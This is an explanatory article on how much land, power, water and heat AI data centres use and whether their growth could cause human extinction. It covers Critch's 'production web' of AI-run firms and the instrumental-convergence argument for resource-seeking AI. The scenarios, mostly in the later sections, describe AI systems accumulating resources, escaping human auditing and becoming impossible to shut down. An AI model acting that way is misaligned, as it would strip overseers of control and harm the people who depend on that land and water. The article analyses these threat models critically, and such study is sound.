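# AI data centres, land use and human extinction: the catastrophe scenarios and the dispute over how concrete they should be

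## What data centres use, and what a catastrophe scenario has to show

An artificial intelligence (AI) data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train or run AI models, together with their power supply and cooling. Companies now build these sites on the scale of power stations. Some researchers and writers argue that the growth of this infrastructure, whether directed by people or AI systems, could lead to mass death or even human extinction. In their scenarios, machines and the infrastructure that runs them could kill people without needing weapons, by taking the land, energy, water or sunlight people depend on or by changing the climate until people cannot survive. In September 2026, AI researchers who warned of extinction faced public questions about exactly how it would happen.

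Any answer of this kind has to start from what data centres consume now, which is a lot compared with a town's consumption but a small share of the world's.

### Land, power, water and materials

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run chips specialised for AI. It ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. By its latest estimates, the largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). The second largest, at 1,037 MW, is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the AI company Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. This order is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,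 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first in early November, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Reporters have also published the area of the New Carlisle site. Weise and Metz, in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, described 1,200 acres (4.9 square kilometres) of farmland that had been an empty cornfield a year before. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025 and eighteen by October 2026, at an estimated cost of $39.3 billion. If overheads add 20%, Epoch's usual assumption for Amazon, and the site runs at the typical 60–80% of capacity, it draws between 750 and 1,000 MW around the clock, compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. Epoch expects the site to have 1,925 MW of IT power in early 2028.

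Computer buildings take up little of a data centre campus. Epoch AI measured OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 3.5 square kilometres, of which the eight planned computer buildings take up about a tenth. Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometres. Data centres use more land outside the campus than on it. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of American projects, distinguishes the land under the campus from the land used elsewhere to supply its electricity, which includes transmission lines, power plants and solar farms.

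The amount of land needed depends mostly on the power source. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) describes an off-grid site that would use a constant 500 MW, with 90% of its energy from solar panels and 10% from natural gas. The solar farm would cover 19.7 square miles (51 square kilometres), a little less than Manhattan. The gas generators would need 0.04 square miles and the batteries 0.12. At the same ratio, a site using a steady gigawatt (1,000 MW) would need about 100 square kilometres, mostly for solar panels, which is about twenty times the area of the New Carlisle campus.

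The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global demand. The 2025 figure is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the world consumed that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a later, slightly higher IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario. These totals cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Consumption at AI-focused sites, the fastest-growing part, rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The 99 AI sites in Epoch's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including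 overheads, which equals 107 to 143 TWh a year at typical loads.

Water use is harder to measure because the total depends on what is counted. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, includes the footprint of the energy supply, so much of the water and land in its totals is used at power plants rather than data centres. It projects 9.3 trillion litres of water use in 2030, which Data Centre Review's *UN warns AI data centres cannot be judged on carbon alone* (2026) compares with the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That works out at about 20 litres per person per day, a very low standard of need. The projected land footprint exceeds 14,500 square kilometres, which UNRIC's *UN Scientists* puts at roughly twice the size of the Jakarta metropolitan area. Data Centre Review attributes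 these figures to "data centres powering AI", but the electricity figure behind them, 945 TWh, nearly matches the IEA's projection for all data centres. Heavy water use at the data centre itself is partly a design choice. New Carlisle cools its chips mainly with outside air, though Weise and Metz still expected it to use millions of gallons a year.

A rack of AI servers is the size of a large refrigerator and can weigh more than a pick-up truck. By 2027, according to the IEA, one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the cooling system has to remove as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. Racks need high-bandwidth memory, which the agency expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. They also need transformers and power electronics, some of which depend on critical inputs from a few producers, notably in China. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.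 The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term forecasts less likely, but says growth could be faster after 2030 if investment clears them.

### Six links

Nothing in these figures amounts to a threat to human survival. A scenario that starts here and finishes with mass death has to supply everything in between, and the chain has six links:

1. Something drives the growth: a company, a population of AI-run firms or a single AI system has a reason to keep building.
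2. The growth becomes large enough to matter to a country or a planet, despite shortages of chips, turbines, money and energy.
3. It collides with something that people need and cannot easily replace, such as cropland, fresh water or a survivable temperature.
4. People, laws and markets fail to stop it.
5. Hardship turns into mass death, by a route that the scenario can name.
6. For extinction, the last survivors die too.

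Scenario writers tend to spend their effort on the start of the chain, where there are trends to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Total consumption is growing more slowly. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in the year before, and at that rate they would need about 26 years to reach the world's 2025 consumption. Sustaining that growth would mean solving each shortage on schedule for a quarter of a century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction, openly assumes in its economic model that energy will not hold growth back, because enough investment can get round many physical limits. A reader who doubts that assumption will also doubt most scenarios in which infrastructure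 grows fast.

Even very large growth in data centres need not reduce the food supply. The off-grid design study cites an estimate that the American southwest alone has suitable land for more than 1,200 gigawatts of new power, over twenty times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. A catastrophe scenario therefore has to explain why builders would move from desert to farmland, or how data centres would harm people in some other way, such as through heat or polluted air.

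A catastrophe scenario also has to explain why the ordinary constraints on construction fail. Several are working now. The IEA describes local opposition to projects, strained planning systems, and an industry whose investments have outgrown company balance sheets, so cautious investors could slow it. Builders sometimes get around these constraints. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), its owner placed the gas turbines that power it across the border in Mississippi, perhaps because permission would come sooner there. A catastrophe would require far more than one firm finding an easier regulator. Every government with the power to intervene would have to fail to stop the harm, even after people started to die.

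Higher electricity bills make people poorer, and poverty does kill, but a scenario in which they lead to billions of deaths has to include what people run out of and why trade, relief or migration cannot make up for it. An extinction scenario has to include more. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would still be alive across several continents, many of them presumably in the places where the disaster was mildest. The human demand for land and water that caused the conflict would also fall as people died, so the scenario needs a cause that keeps killing people after they have stopped competing much for either.

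### Who does the building

At present, human companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for them. The capital spending of the largest technology firms passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. This cause of growth is measurable, but it has a limit, because a company that covered the farmland that feeds its customers would lose the people it sells to.

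AI-run firms that compete with one another would escape that limit if they could also sell to one another. Growiec and Prettner describe how such an economy might arise without anybody choosing it. Each business hands decisions to AI because AI is cheaper and faster, and a business that keeps humans in charge falls behind rivals that do not. They borrow the idea of a "production web" from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who use the term for a set of companies that operate with no human involvement and whose activity no longer serves human values. This could happen even if no firm had unusual goals. The pressure comes from competition, so fixing the goals of one system would not relieve it.

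The remaining candidate is a single misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and it is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users want it to have. Growiec and Prettner think one system could come to dominate even if several started together, because software copies itself perfectly onto any available hardware and small leads compound. In this version, the AI's own plans create the demand for data centres and power plants, and human customers and investors no longer play a part.

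*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard explanation of why an AI might seek land or electricity, which goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The explanation distinguishes final goals, which an agent ultimately aims at, from instrumental goals, which are useful only because they help with something else. More computers would help an AI prove theorems, design drugs or forecast the weather, and computers need electricity, which in turn needs land or fuel. Systems with very different final goals should therefore converge on some of the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. It doesn't require an AI to hate people or be conscious. Growiec and Prettner note that a clash of objectives over energy or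 computing power is enough.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from a 2003 paper, is the first well-known example. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no ill will, but it can always make more paperclips, so it converts the Earth, and later a growing part of space, into factories for them. The goal is deliberately silly, to show that almost any goal would lead to the same result if it has no upper limit and leaves out human welfare. An AI that wanted only ten paperclips, and would then stop, would have little use for so much land.

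Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who does not believe that a superintelligence would be so single-minded that it failed to care about human values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Bostrom's reply is the orthogonality principle, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. This is hard to fault as a statement about what is possible, since a system could know what people value without caring about it. But it does not establish how likely a badly aimed superintelligence is, which depends on how developers train these systems and how well they can check the result. The resource argument has a similar limit. It gives an AI a motive to acquire more resources, and so a cause of growth, but it does not show that the AI could overcome human resistance, or that taking farmland would serve it better than buying desert.

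### Catastrophe and extinction, sudden and slow

Writers on AI risk use the word "catastrophe" loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used interchangeably on both sides of the debate, including in work by Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent researchers. Extinction is the death of every human, but an event that leaves billions alive can still be a catastrophe if people permanently lose control of their future. The philosopher Toby Ord defines "existential risk" as any threat to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and also a permanent collapse or dictatorship that people live through. An argument can be convincing about catastrophe but weak about extinction, because a case for extinction must also show that nobody would survive.

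Pace also matters. Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative one alongside it, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. These harms are usually classed as ethical or social risks, and none would be existential alone. The threshold distinguishes her hypothesis from a long series of setbacks, because beyond it societies can no longer absorb the damage.

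Infrastructure scenarios can be sudden or gradual, and the six links apply differently to each. In a sudden takeover by one superintelligence, hardly anyone gets the chance to object, so the scenario mainly has to explain how the AI could act so fast, rather than why law and markets failed. A slow build-out requires less advanced technology, but it gives people years to notice that water is running short and respond, so its author has to explain why they don't. Growiec and Prettner also allow for a mixed case, in which an AI takes control and people live on for some time under a growing background risk, until a chance event or a new AI capability leads to extinction.

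### Scenarios and threat models

A threat model is a general account of which systems cause harm, by what mechanism and under what conditions. "Competing AI-run firms will exhaust resources that humans need, because any firm that holds back loses to the others" is a threat model. A scenario turns it into a sequence of events with companies, dates and places, and might include a harvest that fails in a particular year. *AI Risk Concrete Stories* (2024), a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate began, describes such narratives as a way to make abstract risks more tangible and refers readers to a separate entry for threat models.

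A specific story and a threat model call for different kinds of criticism. If each of the six links in a story has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of about 26%, and every added detail, such as the year or the name of the company, lowers it further. A threat model covers many chains, so it is at least as probable as any one story told under it, and a mistake in the story may not undermine the model. However, a threat model can leave out the cause of death. "Firms exhaust resources that humans need" sounds complete, but it describes only a conflict with human needs and assumes the deaths without explaining them.

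## How much land and heat a planet-wide build-out would involve

Two of the best-known people in AI have predicted that data centres will spread over much or all of the Earth's surface. Neither showed any calculations, but the main inputs are public, so readers can estimate what such a build-out would require and when it could happen.

### What Altman and Sutskever said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his prediction on episode 599 of the comedian Theo Von's podcast *This Past Weekend*, released on 23 July 2025. Von asked how big data centres would need to be. Altman described the construction site in Abilene, which had reminded him of a computer's motherboard from the air, and the two talked about how planets look in science fiction films. When Von asked whether he knew where all this was heading, Altman said he didn't, but guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in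 data centers over time". He immediately added that he was unsure, because companies might put them in space instead, perhaps in a "big Dyson sphere" (a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors around the Sun).

He gave no date or area and did not say that anyone would lose their land. His only confident claim was that the world needs a lot more processing power. He wasn't issuing a warning, and Fortune (2025) reported that he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI but offered a hopeful vision. The headline of *Future Slop*, a hostile commentary in The Daily Grail, quotes him as saying that "we're going to need to tile the entire Earth", which is stronger than anything in the transcript. He did say he expected "tiling data centers on Earth" in the short term and possibly the long term. The same commentary quotes his answer on the environment, that burning "a little bit more gas" would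 be worth it if AI then helped people develop fusion power.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, went further. He thought it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres would cover "the entire surface of the earth". The remark appears in The Guardian's short film *Ilya* (2023), which uses interviews recorded for the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, so he probably made it before ChatGPT existed. He was describing an "avalanche" of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the film defines as a computer system that can do any human task, only better.

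Sutskever also gave a reason why people might not be able to prevent this. Humans are fond of animals, he said, but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected a similar relationship by default between people and AGIs that were "truly autonomous and operating on their own behalf". This is close to a threat model, though he did not say how people would die or that everyone would. He wanted countries to cooperate on building AGI so that things would go better.

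### The land calculation

Solar panels would take up most of the land, so the total depends mainly on how much energy a solar farm yields per acre. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) measured this for the United States in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*. They used satellite images to outline nearly every ground-mounted plant above 5 MW that opened between 2007 and 2019, according to Berkeley Lab's *Utility-scale PV’s power (MW/acre) and energy (MWh/acre) density have improved significantly* (2022). Plants with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours per acre per year. Plants whose panels follow the Sun produced 394, because their rows are further apart. Averaged over the year, these yields are 12.6 and 11.1 watts per square metre.

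A solar farm that has to run a data centre through the night delivers somewhat less power per square metre, because it needs spare panels and loses some energy in its batteries. The off-grid design study for a 500 MW site works out at about 9 watts per square metre. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could spot an alien civilisation's solar farms, uses an older and lower estimate of 5.4. Ten watts per square metre is a reasonable round figure for sunny places but a high one for wheat fields in Canada or Russia.

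At 10 watts per square metre, a terawatt (TW, or 1,000 gigawatts) of continuous power needs 100,000 square kilometres of solar farm, about the area of South Korea. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) puts world cropland at about 1,600 million hectares, or 16 million square kilometres. Covering all of it with solar farms would yield about 160 TW.

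Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, up from about 47 in 2024. To reach 160 TW, consumption would have to grow about 2,900-fold, or 11.5 doublings. The table gives approximate dates for reaching this and other levels, counting from the middle of 2025.

| Continuous power | Doublings from 55 GW | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
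| 1 TW (solar farms the size of South Korea) | 4.2 | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 |
| 16 TW (a tenth of world cropland) | 8.2 | 2033 | 2041 | 2058 |
| 160 TW (all world cropland) | 11.5 | 2037 | 2048 | 2071 |
| 1,900 TW (waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide) | 15.1 | 2040 | 2055 | 2085 |

When cropland runs out depends much more on the growth rate than on the yield of solar farms. If the true yield is 5.4 watts per square metre instead of 10, cropland runs out less than one doubling sooner. But doubling every four years instead of every year delays it by more than three decades.

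There is some evidence for each growth rate. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly faster than doubling every year. The 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025 corresponds to doubling every 1.7 years. The 17% rise in total consumption corresponds to doubling every 4.4 years, which would put the cropland date at about 2076. The total is the right number to use for land, but if AI sites keep growing faster than the rest, they will make up most of the total and its growth rate will approach theirs.

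Exponential growth also makes it easy to overlook how much would have to be built in the final doubling, which would cover 8 million square kilometres, an area equal to half the world's cropland. If that doubling took one year, builders would use more than ten times as much land in that year as farmers added to the world's cropland between 2001 and 2023. At an average output of 25% of rated capacity, the new panels would need a total rated capacity of 320 TW. Tesla and SpaceX aim to make 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year, and producing the panels in time would take 3,200 times that manufacturing capacity.

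Builders could also use other land. Farms and pastures together cover 48 million square kilometres, according to the FAO, so about 32 million are grassland, which could supply another 320 TW. Deserts could supply more. But builders might prefer cropland because it is flat and close to roads, water and power lines. Famine could begin long before all the cropland was gone, since losing a tenth of it takes only eight doublings.

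Human needs alone would never require so much energy. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* cites research from 2022 suggesting that well-being may stop rising at about 75 gigajoules per person per year. At that level, panels on 3% of the world's land could supply ten billion people, even with the lower solar yield. A planet-wide build-out would therefore require demand for computing to keep growing after people have what they need.

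Data centres would need far less land with a compact power source. The New Carlisle campus draws roughly 180 watts per square metre of its site, nearly twenty times what a solar farm yields. If fusion plants of negligible size supplied the electricity, 160 TW of data centres would fit into about 900,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Nigeria. That could leave enough land to grow food, but heat would then be the problem.

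### The heat calculation

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. A useful comparison for the climate is a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, which makes the Earth retain about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. Across the planet's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that comes to about 1,900 terawatts. This is more than eighty times the total energy use, including fuel for vehicles and heating, that the technosignature study projects for humanity in 2030. Starting from 55 gigawatts, data centres would have to double their power use about 15 times to reach that level.

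The source of the electricity matters because only heat that the Earth would not otherwise have absorbed counts towards the total. Solar panels on the ground catch sunlight that would mostly have warmed the soil anyway. They turn some of it into electricity, which the computers turn back into heat, so these conversions add no heat to the planet as a whole.

The panels can still add heat by being darker than the land they cover. Suppose that a solar farm reflects five percentage points less sunlight than the field it replaced, and that an average of 200 watts of sunlight reaches each square metre. The site then absorbs an extra 10 watts per square metre, about as much as its electrical output. The extra heat could be two or three times as large on pale desert sand and close to zero on dark ground. The amount of available land limits the effect of ground solar on the global climate. Covering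 all cropland would add about 160 TW of heat in this example, a twelfth of the yardstick. Even covering every continent would yield only about 1,500 TW of electricity.

Fission and fusion release energy stored in atomic nuclei, so all of their heat is new. A typical fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest into a river, the sea or the air. With plants like these, the total heat would reach 1,900 TW when data centres were using about 630 TW, after 13.5 doublings instead of 15. Fusion plants that drive steam turbines would have a similar problem. Today's types of fission reactor would run out of fuel first, since at 630 TW they would use up the world's identified uranium in about three weeks. Fission on this scale would need breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, or uranium extracted from seawater.

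Satellites that collect sunlight and beam the power down would also add heat, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Burning gas and coal releases new heat too, but the resulting carbon dioxide warms the planet far more. Land is therefore the first planetary limit for ground solar, while heat is the first for fusion, beamed power and advanced fission. The heat limit would also apply in the future Altman hopes for, where fusion makes energy almost limitless on Earth.

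At 1,900 TW, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 would eventually raise temperatures by about 3°C. That could cause enormous suffering, but people could survive it because large parts of the planet would remain habitable. However, consumption that had already doubled fifteen times might keep growing. Two more doublings would quadruple the extra heat, and warming would approach 12°C if the climate responded in proportion. The oceans would delay some of this warming by decades, but with consumption doubling every year, two or three more years of construction would be enough to eventually turn a bad climate into a lethal one.

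Local effects would come earlier. New Carlisle gives off 180 watts of heat per square metre, close to the average sunlight reaching the ground. Wind carries this heat away from a single campus of a few square kilometres, but a region covered in such campuses would have roughly twice its natural supply of heat. People there might have to leave while the global average temperature had hardly changed.

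### Chips, turbines, grids and money

The dates in the table assume that nothing slows the growth, but bottlenecks already are. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), they have kept its central outlook for 2030 close to what it projected in 2025, despite the boom in investment. The outlook is 950 TWh for the year, an average of 108 gigawatts. Doubling every year from 2025 would give about sixteen times that much in 2030, and even doubling every four years would give slightly more.

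Power is the most immediate constraint, and for now most of it will not come from new solar farms. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Gas plants take up little land, but turbines are scarce. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by you2idea, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that turbine makers had sold out through 2030, mainly because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. He said those parts arrive 12 to 18 months after everything else in a turbine.

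Data centres also need more generating capacity than their chips alone require. Musk's team allows up to 40% extra for cooling on the hottest days, then another 20–25% so it can take generators offline for servicing. With networking and storage included, about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips require a gigawatt of generation. The IEA similarly found that sites with their own gas plants have to build 30–70% more capacity than they use. It expects such plants to provide 15 to 27 gigawatts for data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the planned American projects have begun clearing land or building.

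Connecting to the grid is slow too. Musk complained that a utility will spend a year just studying a request for a large connection. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital data centre start-up Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that permits alone take five to ten years for a new 100 MW power project in North America. Both men have a commercial interest in making it sound difficult to build data centres on Earth, but the IEA, which has no such interest, also reports slow grid connections.

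Chip supply could be harder to expand than power. Musk put the world's computing capacity at 20 to 25 gigawatts and said existing chip factories could not produce enough for his plans, so he wants to build his own. He would still have to start with machines from about five suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML. He thinks China has not caught up in advanced chips mainly because it lacks ASML's machines, which suggests that money and political will cannot quickly replace a missing supplier.

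Cost would be a barrier even if every part were available. New Carlisle has cost roughly $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a terawatt of data centres would cost $40 trillion, about a third of the world's annual output, and 160 TW would cost more than fifty years of world output. The IEA notes that five technology companies already invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production. Spending on that scale can double a few more times, but not eleven times unless the economy also grows enormously.

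More efficient computers have not so far reduced AI's total energy consumption. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Consumption rose anyway because many more people used AI, and because newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

Together these shortages make yearly doubling implausible for the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the 2040s, because most of them come from how fast human workers, factories and permit offices operate, and scenarios of very fast growth, such as *AI 2027*, assume that robots will build more robots and factories. Without something like that, it is hard to see how total consumption could double every year, or even every two years, for long enough to threaten the world's cropland. On the current trend,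 it would not do so until the 2070s or later.

### Data centres in orbit

Musk proposes to avoid these shortages by putting data centres in orbit. He told Patel that within 36 months, and perhaps 30, space would be the cheapest place to run AI. By his estimate, a solar panel in orbit produces about five times as much energy as one on Earth, because there is no night, weather or atmosphere to block the light, and it needs no batteries.

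Patel objected that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning a data centre, and that most of the rest is chips, which are hard to repair in orbit. On those figures, even free electricity would cut the total by 15% at most. Musk answered that chips are reliable once they have passed their early tests, and that the real difficulty on Earth is getting enough electricity at all. That is a good argument for putting data centres in space if builders cannot get power any other way, but a much weaker one for expecting orbit to be cheaper.

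Cooling in space is possible but awkward. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a gigawatt data centre would need at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators. The solar panels to power it would cover about three times that area.

Weight is a bigger obstacle than area. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing for every ton launched, including the solar panels and radiators. Nvidia's recent GB200 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, so the computers alone would use up the entire weight allowance. Engineers could strip out much of the steel, and newer racks draw more power per ton, but the target still leaves little weight for everything else.

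At 100 kilowatts per ton, a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would weigh 10,000 tons. Launch to low orbit now costs very roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram, which would add $15–30 billion per gigawatt, compared with a total of about $40 billion for a site on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $2 billion, and would no longer decide whether to build in orbit or on the ground.

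Google is also working towards that price. Its Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly satellites carrying its AI chips in tight formation and link them by laser. The company plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet, a satellite-imaging firm. Its researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The launch cost per kilowatt would then be similar to the energy cost of a data centre on the ground. That date is several years later than Musk's, and Google has less to gain than Musk from selling launches.

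If orbital data centres work, they relieve the planetary limits on both land and heat. They need almost no land, and they have an advantage over satellites that beam power to the ground because they radiate their heat into space and send only data down to Earth.

How much the satellites could help depends on how many can be launched. Musk says 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Launching that much every year would require more than one flight an hour, and each year's launches would save about 10,000 square kilometres of solar farm. He expects launches to reach a few hundred gigawatts a year within five years, and thinks fuel supply would become a problem at around a terawatt a year. If the satellites lasted five years, launching a terawatt a year would keep only 5 TW running. That is about 3% of what solar farms on the world's cropland could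 supply, and growth on a planetary scale would soon exceed it.

For anything larger, Musk proposes to make the satellites' parts on the Moon and launch them into space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult. He thinks this could add a petawatt, or 1,000 TW, every year. His figures at this scale are imprecise. He said that a millionth of the Sun's output is about 100,000 times the electricity people now generate, but it is closer to 100 million times. Still, industry on the Moon would remove the need to cover the Earth, if it were built before land ran short.

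Builders would also need a reason to choose orbit. When Patel suggested covering Nevada in solar panels first, Musk replied, "Try getting the permits for that." Johnston gives the same reason for going to orbit. Space attracts both men partly because law and local opposition still protect land on Earth. If those protections failed, builders would have less reason to leave, and taking sunny land might well be cheaper than launching data centres into space.

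## Critch's scenario of AI-run companies that use up land, water and air

Law and local opposition still keep data centres off most farmland, so anyone describing a scenario in which machines take it has to explain how those protections fail. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, offered one explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems or groups exist at once and none rules the rest. In his story, companies automate to keep up with one another, and the resulting economy uses up what people need to survive. People die as a result, although nobody sets out to attack humanity.

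### How the companies take over

The story starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and even settle conflicts between them. As the software spreads to nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives, firms that keep humans in charge fall behind.

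The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they come to trade mainly with one another. They include materials, real estate, construction and utility companies, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms, which Critch calls the production web, can supply everything they need to run and expand. One of them then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

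Life is good at this stage because the web sells people an abundance of goods at very low prices, but people are losing track of what it does. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers cannot show that the firms cause harm, because antitrust policy judges companies by whether consumers benefit, and consumers are doing very well. Even the firms' human board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

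Eventually everyone realises that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the web's facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Critch ends the story with a single sentence in which arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer survive. He doesn't say what the firms do with the land, how much of it they take or how many years this lasts.

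Critch also gives other versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, the companies are programs that trade in a new digital currency and win people over with free houses and food. At the start of the second year, three of the companies begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If every factory covered a square kilometre and none shut down, a single factory and its descendants would fill all the land on Earth in about eleven days. In Critch's telling, the expansion lasts for months and factories close when their resources run out, but he gives no figures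 for the energy or materials that would determine the actual pace.

### Why nobody has to intend harm

Critch uses these versions to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps heading for the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can walk in front without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (posting as tkgilbert), who helped with the concept, explained that a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators, can matter more than what any particular firm does.

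In the production web, competition drives the process toward much the same outcome whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company would not be enough, and could be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. He wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that this level still has to be worked out.

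The people in the story all have ordinary motives. Managers want to save time and governments want growth. Many may wish everyone would slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. In the comments under his post, Critch described this as a failure to bargain.

He has since given ill will, or at least indifference, a larger role. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual automation at 50%, on top of a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems. He expected the last deaths from the gradual process between 2040 and 2050. His main reason was that 1–10% of people would accept machines as humanity's successors, and the machine economy would make those people more powerful until it replaced them too. He based the 1–10% estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues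 in AI. He thought more than 1% of them, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with human extinction.

One man's conversations are weak evidence of how people would act if their own families were starving. But the change fills a gap in the 2021 story, where it is hard to see why everyone would keep supporting the companies after understanding the danger. In the later version, some people understand the danger and support the companies anyway.

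### The human fragility argument

The abrupt ending of the production web story relies on an argument from the previous year. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define "prepotent" AI as technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop even if they all agreed to try. It need not be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond. It also need not be a single system, so an economy of machines could qualify.

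People can live only within narrow limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and tolerable levels of heat, pressure and radiation. Machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger infer that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a prepotent technology would probably bring about one of them unless people worked hard to make it safe. They call this the human fragility argument, and compare the chance of human survival to the chance that a randomly chosen planet would support human life.

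The comparison with a random planet overstates the danger. A machine economy would start from the Earth as it is and change only what was worth the cost. Farmland is relatively cheap to take over, but changing the composition of the atmosphere is extremely expensive. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much care people take, and they don't quantify it. Their argument does show that people would have to protect many different conditions at once, since losing any one could be fatal.

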